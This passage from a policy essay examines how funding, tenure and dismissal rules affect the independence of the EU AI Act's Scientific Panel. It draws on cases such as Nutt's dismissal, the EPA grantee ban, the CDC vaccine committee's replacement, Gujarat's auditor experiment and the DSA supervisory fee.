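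Five other members resigned within a fortnight of Nutt's dismissal, and Nutt set up an independent committee that continued to publish on the harms of drugs. After protests from scientists, the government adopted its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. Under the principles, advisers may make their advice public, even when it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Ministers should normally meet the advisory committee's chair before rejecting its advice, and should explain why they reject it.

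The principles would have made it harder to justify dismissing Nutt, but they do not forbid such a dismissal. They also ask government and advisers not to undermine mutual trust, and a future minister could accuse an outspoken adviser of doing so. The principles did not stop Parliament from passing a 2011 law that removed the requirement for the council to include people with experience in particular professions, such as medicine and pharmacy.

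The Scientific Panel has no equivalent right to speak publicly. The regulation doesn't forbid members from criticising the Commission on the basis of published evidence, but an explicit right would help, because members who are unsure whether they may speak will probably stay quiet.

### An ethics rule that excluded the agency's own grantees

In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, barred anyone holding an agency grant from serving on its advisory committees. He argued that scientists could not advise the agency independently while taking its money, and said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years.

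The argument has some basis, since an adviser who fears for her grant may hesitate to criticise the agency. But the agency awarded its grants through competitive review, and federal ethics rules already allowed grant holders to advise on general policy matters. Pruitt's directive also exempted grants to state, tribal and local governments, and did not similarly ban scientists with industry funding. It therefore removed many academics who studied pollution but still allowed consultants to polluting companies to serve.

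Courts struck the ban down in 2020. In *NRDC v. EPA*, a federal court in New York found that the agency had not properly explained the change, and later annulled the ban. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, a federal appeals court in Washington also ruled against the ban, because the agency had ignored its own earlier view that grant holders could give sound advice. The agency decided not to appeal the New York ruling. By then the ban had been in force for more than two years, and some scientists had already given up a seat or a grant.

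Neither court held that a government may never exclude grant holders. They required the agency to explain itself, so a better-reasoned ban might have survived. Strict conflict-of-interest rules do not always make a panel more independent, because the party that writes them can choose which ties to count. By counting only public money, it can tilt a committee towards industry.

The agency also disbanded a group of specialists who were helping its clean-air committee review fine-particle pollution. In October 2019, many of them met again without the agency's support and recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. The agency kept the limit at 12 in 2020, but lowered it to 9 in 2024 under a new administration. The specialists had no official role by then, but they could publish their advice because the studies they relied on were public. Members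 of the EU's panel could do the same with published safety research, but not with a provider's internal test results.

Later governments used blunter methods. In March 2021, the Biden administration dismissed every member of the agency's two main scientific committees, saying it wanted to restore their integrity. The second Trump administration dismissed all their successors in January 2025. Once one government has replaced a committee to correct its balance, the next can easily claim to be doing the same.

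### A vaccine committee replaced in two days

On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines. He wrote that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest, that it had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines, and that only replacing every member could restore public trust. He named eight new members two days later.

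The dismissed members replied in the medical journal *JAMA* that the sudden change had left the country's vaccine programme critically weakened. Their defenders pointed out that members already had to declare their ties and stand aside where they had a conflict, and declared conflicts had fallen to a historic low. Low rates of conflict don't prove that the committee always gave good advice, but if conflicts had been the real concern, Kennedy could have removed only the members who had them. His department gave another reason in its announcement, which was that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028.

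The members' terms ended in different years so that no government could quickly replace them all. This protection failed because the secretary could end their terms early. Under a strict reading of conflict rules, the new members' past work would also have counted as a conflict of interest. Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, for example, had worked as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck.

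In December 2025, the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccination at birth for every baby, and to leave the decision to parents and doctors when the mother has tested negative. American doctors had followed the old recommendation since 1991. A secretary who had long criticised vaccines had chosen all the committee's members, so outsiders can infer little from the vote about whether the evidence had changed, even though supporters could say that the committee was supposed to reconsider old advice.

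The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in federal court in Boston. They relied partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to be fairly balanced and protects their advice from inappropriate influence by the appointing authority or special interests. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy provisionally suspended the appointments of 13 members and the new committee's votes. The order could be appealed and did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed.

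EU law on the panel has no equivalent of the American rule on the appointing authority. A court could try to derive one from the no-instruction rule and the duty of impartiality, but adding a single sentence to the Commission's regulation would be far more reliable.

### Governments as editors of climate science

In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments influence the text rather than the membership. Scientists write its long reports and a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject changes that would contradict the underlying report.

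This usually stops governments from inserting false statements, but they can still delete true ones. After the approval meeting in Berlin in April 2014, Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, publicly complained that delegates had insisted on removing almost three-quarters of his part of the summary because negotiators on one side or another found it inconvenient. He thought the process created a conflict of interest, since many of the people who approved the text were also negotiating a climate treaty.

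Line-by-line approval has an advantage, because governments that have accepted every sentence can hardly dispute the science afterwards. The full chapters also stay in the scientists' own words, so readers can find out what the delegates removed, and Stavins himself directed readers to those chapters.

An enforcement panel has much less to gain from this arrangement, since the AI Office needs to know what the experts think and doesn't need governments to endorse their views. The regulation gives neither the Commission nor the secretariat a right to edit the panel's opinions, but the secretariat can withhold confidential material before publication and could easily remove embarrassing sentences at that stage. The panel could prevent this by keeping its own final version and having the rapporteur check that each deletion falls under an exemption.

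### Which protections would hold for the panel

Fixed terms gave Jóri and the American vaccine advisers little security, because governments cut them short. The Scientific Panel's listed grounds for dismissal make early removal harder, but its terms are so short that the Commission can usually wait for them to expire. If the terms were staggered so that a third of the seats came up at a time, a single Commission decision could not replace the whole panel. A single non-renewable term of four or five years would remove the hope of reappointment, but it would also lock in some members whose knowledge goes out of date quickly. A renewable term, with published criteria for renewal and written reasons for any refusal, may therefore be the better choice in AI.

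Advisers' control of their agenda is harder to protect by law. The right to start an alert is a stronger protection against a minister who would rather not ask for advice than anything Nutt's council or the vaccine committee had. But members need time, staff and data to use that right, and the Commission controls most of these.

Courts helped in several of the cases, mostly by forcing governments to follow their own procedures, but they were slow. The judgment against Hungary came in April 2014, more than two years after Jóri had left and only months before his term would have ended. A panel member whom the Commission dismissed unlawfully could ask the General Court to annul the decision, since it would concern her directly. Her term would last only two years, so she would probably need an interim order to get her seat back before it ended.

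## Who pays for the advice

The Commission can also put financial pressure on the panel, because it pays members for reports the AI Office requests but not for alerts they draft on their own initiative.

### Four sources of money

A company can pay an expert directly to examine its product, or a law can make every company in the industry pay a levy to a public body that pays the experts. The money can also come from general taxation or a philanthropic donor. Under each arrangement, whoever controls the money can withdraw it, and the threat to independence is greatest when they can cut off one expert after reading what she wrote.

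| Source of the money | Who can withhold it | From whom | What they have usually seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The company | The expert it hired | Her findings, often in draft |
| A compulsory levy on companies | Lawmakers or the public body, but no single company | The panel as a whole | Several years of advice |
| General taxation | Lawmakers, and officials who hand out paid tasks | The panel, or one expert | The previous year's advice, or the expert's earlier work |
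| Philanthropy | The donor | The expert or her employer | Whatever she published before her grant came up for renewal |

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, show how direct payment can influence judgments. In 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged the companies, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's did the same, its ratings rose to about Moody's level. Differences between the bonds can't explain this, because both agencies rated the same ones, but the evidence comes from only one change at one agency.

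Donors can pay for work that neither companies nor governments want, but they can also stop paying for reasons unrelated to the research. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund promised grants to many people who worked on AI safety. When the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants.

### What panel members earn

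The EU budget pays for the Scientific Panel, so no AI provider can cut off a member's fee. The preamble to the European Commission's regulation on the panel calls for "adequate remuneration", but Article 9 limits payment to rapporteurs and contributors on tasks the AI Office has requested. Each task normally has three of them, and the other 57 members earn nothing from it.

The European Commission's call for applications requires all members, including unpaid ones, to attend meetings consistently, help prepare them and comment on draft documents. Under the Commission's earlier rules for scientific committees in other fields, members received €385 for each day of meetings, and rapporteurs received an additional sum based on workload.

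Neither the regulation nor the call gives a daily rate, but €450 is the most likely figure. The regulation's preamble says pay should follow Article 237 of the EU's financial rules. *Experts*, a page from CINEA, the EU agency for climate and infrastructure projects, gives €450 a day as the maximum for experts hired under that article. The European Commission's *Contracts*, a guide for outside experts who assess and monitor EU-funded projects, gives the same rate.

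That guide also describes terms under which the Commission pays only for work it has specifically assigned, up to a maximum in the contract, and only after approving the result. If the panel's contracts copy these terms, an official who disliked a rapporteur's opinion could delay her fee by asking for changes. The contracts should make clear that approval means checking that the work is complete, and does not depend on its conclusions.

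The rule on pay has its worst effect on alerts, which members may work on but aren't paid for. If five members each spend 15 days testing a model and drafting an alert, together they give up €33,750 that they could have earned, at €450 a day, by working on reports for the AI Office instead. The Office may also not welcome an alert, particularly if it concerns a model that officials have already decided to take no action on.

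Article 9 could also cause problems for national authorities. When a market surveillance authority asks for the panel's help and the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. On a literal reading, they earn nothing because the request came from the authority. The AI Office could avoid this by passing the request on as its own. Article 69 of the AI Act allows the EU to charge member states for the experts' help, but the Commission's regulation does not set a charge.

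All members can claim travel costs for panel activities, and the secretariat can also cover living expenses where it thinks this appropriate. These payments depend on available funds in the Commission's annual budget. A shortage late in the year could therefore prevent a meeting about an alert, even if nobody intended that.

The Commission does not seem to have published a budget for the panel. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026), the plan for a large EU technology fund, lists enforcement of the AI Act among its aims. It sets aside about €22 million from 2025 to 2027 for support work, including outside technical and economic expertise, but much of this work is not about AI, and it is unclear whether the fund pays for the panel. If it does, the panel's money is not fully secure, because in October 2025 the Commission cut several of the fund's projects and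 cancelled two strands of work to make room for new priorities. The programme also ends in 2027, before the members' terms do.

The fees themselves are low. If the AI Office requested ten tasks a year and each took three members 15 days, the fees would total about €200,000 a year. Paying all 60 members for ten days of meetings and reading would add €270,000.

### How low pay can increase dependence

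A member who spends 15 days on a task earns €6,750 before tax. That supplements a salary but is too little to live on, so every member needs another employer. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia. AI companies fund a good deal of academic research, as ICCL warned before the panel existed.

The fee may also be too low to compensate a member's employer for her time. Suppose a university spends €130,000 a year on salary and social contributions for a professor who works 215 days, or about €605 a day. If she gives the panel 20 days, the university loses about €12,100 worth of her time. At €450 a day, her fee would cover only €9,000 of that, even if she gave the university all of it. A rich university may accept the loss for the prestige, but a small research group that depends on a few grants may not, and a self-employed expert has no employer to absorb it.

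Low pay favours advisers whose employers or donors will subsidise their work for the panel, and those sponsors may have their own views on AI regulation. It also makes a later consulting contract with an AI company more tempting.

Very high pay would create a different kind of dependence. If members earned most of their income from the panel, they would have a strong reason to please the Commission, which decides on renewals. The Commission should probably instead pay members' employers the full cost of releasing them for a fixed number of days, and pay self-employed members an equivalent amount. It should set the number of days at the start of the term and pay for all of them, regardless of what the members conclude.

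### Paying auditors in Gujarat

The best test of payment rules comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for some of the factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two-year experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system, and the others continued to hire their own auditors.

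Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

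The factories also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a factory from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. The most polluting factories made the largest cuts, probably because they faced the greatest risk once the regulator received accurate reports.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Testing the three measures separately and in every combination would have required eight groups of about 59 plants each, which would have made the results much less precise. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but its effect is also hard to isolate, because all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, after a year's experience of the checks.

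The measures also probably depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor paid from a central pool could still save money by inventing them. Random assignment alone could still leave auditors afraid that the plant would delay their pay. So a government that copied only the central pool might achieve much less than Gujarat did. The state's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

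The lesson applies only partly to the Scientific Panel, because nobody can measure whether a model's risk is "systemic" the way an engineer can remeasure smoke. The AI Office could still repeat a sample of the tests behind a panel opinion. This would be easier than in Gujarat, where a chimney may emit less smoke by the time the engineer returns, because a saved copy of a model stays the same. Testers would have to run each test several times, though, since models' answers vary.

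### Who hires a frontier developer's auditor

Illinois' SB 315 brings the problem of company-paid auditors to frontier AI. When a law requires a developer to have an audit, the developer normally chooses and pays the auditor unless the law gives those jobs to someone else. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have worked this way, requiring developers to retain an outside auditor every year.

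Under that arrangement, the developer can read the auditor's report and then hire someone else for the next one, and the auditor knows this in advance. Losing a customer is a more serious threat to a frontier AI auditor, which has only a few possible customers, than it was to an auditor in Gujarat, which had hundreds. Barring the auditor from owning shares in the developer would not reduce that threat.

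If lawmakers copied the Gujarat experiment, developers would pay a state agency, which would assign each developer an auditor and pay the auditor a fixed fee. The agency would also have another team repeat some of the auditor's tests. So few organisations are qualified that the agency could not assign auditors entirely at random. It would have to exclude those with a current contract from the developer, which might leave only two or three to draw from. But even a draw between two would stop the developer from rewarding the more lenient one.

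Financial audits offer a milder alternative, in which listed companies still pay their auditors but their executives no longer hire them. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, a 2002 American law gave that job to a committee of independent directors at each company. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies.

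An AI law could do something similar at little cost. It could require contracts of three or four years, forbid the developer to end one early without the state's consent, and have the auditor send its report to the state and the developer on the same day. The auditor would still hope for renewal, but the developer could no longer punish it immediately.

### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

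Medicines regulators have long depended on money from the companies they regulate. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications. A full application now costs them more than $4 million. These fees cover well over half the cost of the agency's drug reviews. The European Medicines Agency gets about nine-tenths of its budget from fees and charges.

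A company can't get its fee back if the FDA rejects its drug, so the fee doesn't reward the agency for approving any particular drug. Companies have more influence over the system as a whole. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over how fast it will review applications. If Congress didn't renew them, the agency would lose much of its staff.

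*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, studied the effect of the resulting deadlines and found that approvals bunched in the last weeks before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a severe warning on the label. The first estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

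FDA staff replied that they could not reproduce these results with the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors in their data but stood by their main conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and another group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline.

Faster reviews also help patients. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs under the fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the possible loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 years. Carpenter's result and theirs can both be right, since a deadline may cause some bad decisions and still do more good than harm.

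Neither study shows that a levy makes experts favour the companies that pay it. Carpenter's results point to the deadlines, and a government can charge a levy without setting deadlines. EU law itself sets the European Medicines Agency's 210-day limit for assessing a drug, and the agency can stop the clock while it waits for the company's answers. An AI levy should likewise not give providers a say in how quickly the panel works or what it examines.

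### The EU's fee for large online platforms

The EU already charges large technology companies for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, the Commission supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year it estimates the cost of this supervision and divides it among the companies, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income for the previous year. The total for 2023 was about €45 million.

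Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and the General Court annulled the decisions that set them on 10 September 2025 (*Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission*, T-55/24, and *TikTok Technology v Commission*, T-58/24). The Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a general rule that the Parliament and the Council can block. The court did not abolish the fee, and it kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

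The AI Act contains no such fee for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission couldn't add one through its regulation on the panel unless the Parliament and the Council first changed the Act. The judgments also show that the law should set out the formula in some detail, since companies with large legal departments will challenge any part that officials have improvised.

Meta also had a fair complaint about the cap. A platform that makes a loss has no net income, so it pays nothing however many users it has, and the others pay more. The same cap would work badly for AI. OpenAI spent far more than it earned for years, so it would have paid nothing while its profitable competitors were charged for the work of supervising it.

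### A worked example of a levy

Suppose the panel had an annual budget of €6 million. Of this, €2.4 million would pay 60 members €1,000 a day for 40 days each, and €1.8 million would pay for 12 research staff at €150,000 each. Another €1.5 million would go on computing and independent tests, and €300,000 on travel. These figures are all assumptions.

Only providers of models with systemic risk would pay. They would share a quarter of the budget equally and the rest in proportion to their revenue from general-purpose models in the EU:

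Fee = (€1.5 million ÷ number of providers) + (€4.5 million × the provider's share of total revenue)

With five imaginary providers, the bill would look like this:

| Provider | EU revenue from models | Equal part | Revenue part | Total fee | Fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €5 billion | €300,000 | €2,250,000 | €2,550,000 | 0.05% |
| B | €3 billion | €300,000 | €1,350,000 | €1,650,000 | 0.06% |
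| C | €1 billion | €300,000 | €450,000 | €750,000 | 0.08% |
| D | €800 million | €300,000 | €360,000 | €660,000 | 0.08% |
| E | €200 million | €300,000 | €90,000 | €390,000 | 0.20% |

Every provider pays the equal part because the panel has to understand every provider's models, however much the provider earns. It also means that companies that give their models away pay something. But it makes E pay almost four times as much as A per euro of revenue, so lawmakers might want to reduce it for small firms. If A and B made losses and the law capped fees by profit, as the Digital Services Act does, 70 percent of the budget would have to come from the other three or go unpaid.

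The total collected in fees must not depend on how many providers remain. Suppose the panel's advice led the Commission to take A's model off the market. If A's fee were not replaced, the panel would lose 42 percent of its budget because of its advice. Under this formula, the other four providers would cover the gap, and B's fee would rise from €1.65 million to about €3.1 million. A reserve of one year's budget would spare them a sudden increase.

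Revenue from AI models is hard to measure. A company that builds a model into its search engine or office software can argue that customers are paying for the software rather than the model, and it has an incentive to do so. The law would need to include a rule for such products and require an outside accountant to check the figures. Counting users wouldn't be much easier, because many people reach a model through another company's app.

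A levy would protect the panel from budget cuts but would not change who controls its work. If the money went to the AI Office and Article 9 stayed as it is, members would still draft alerts without pay. Lawmakers could solve this by reserving some of the paid days for work that members start themselves, and by letting the chair release those days once a certain number of colleagues agreed. In this example, an eighth of the 2,400 paid days would cover ten alerts a year, with three members each spending ten days on an alert. Members should receive their fee even if the alert fails to win a majority. Otherwise they would have a financial reason to raise only the concerns that most of their colleagues already share.
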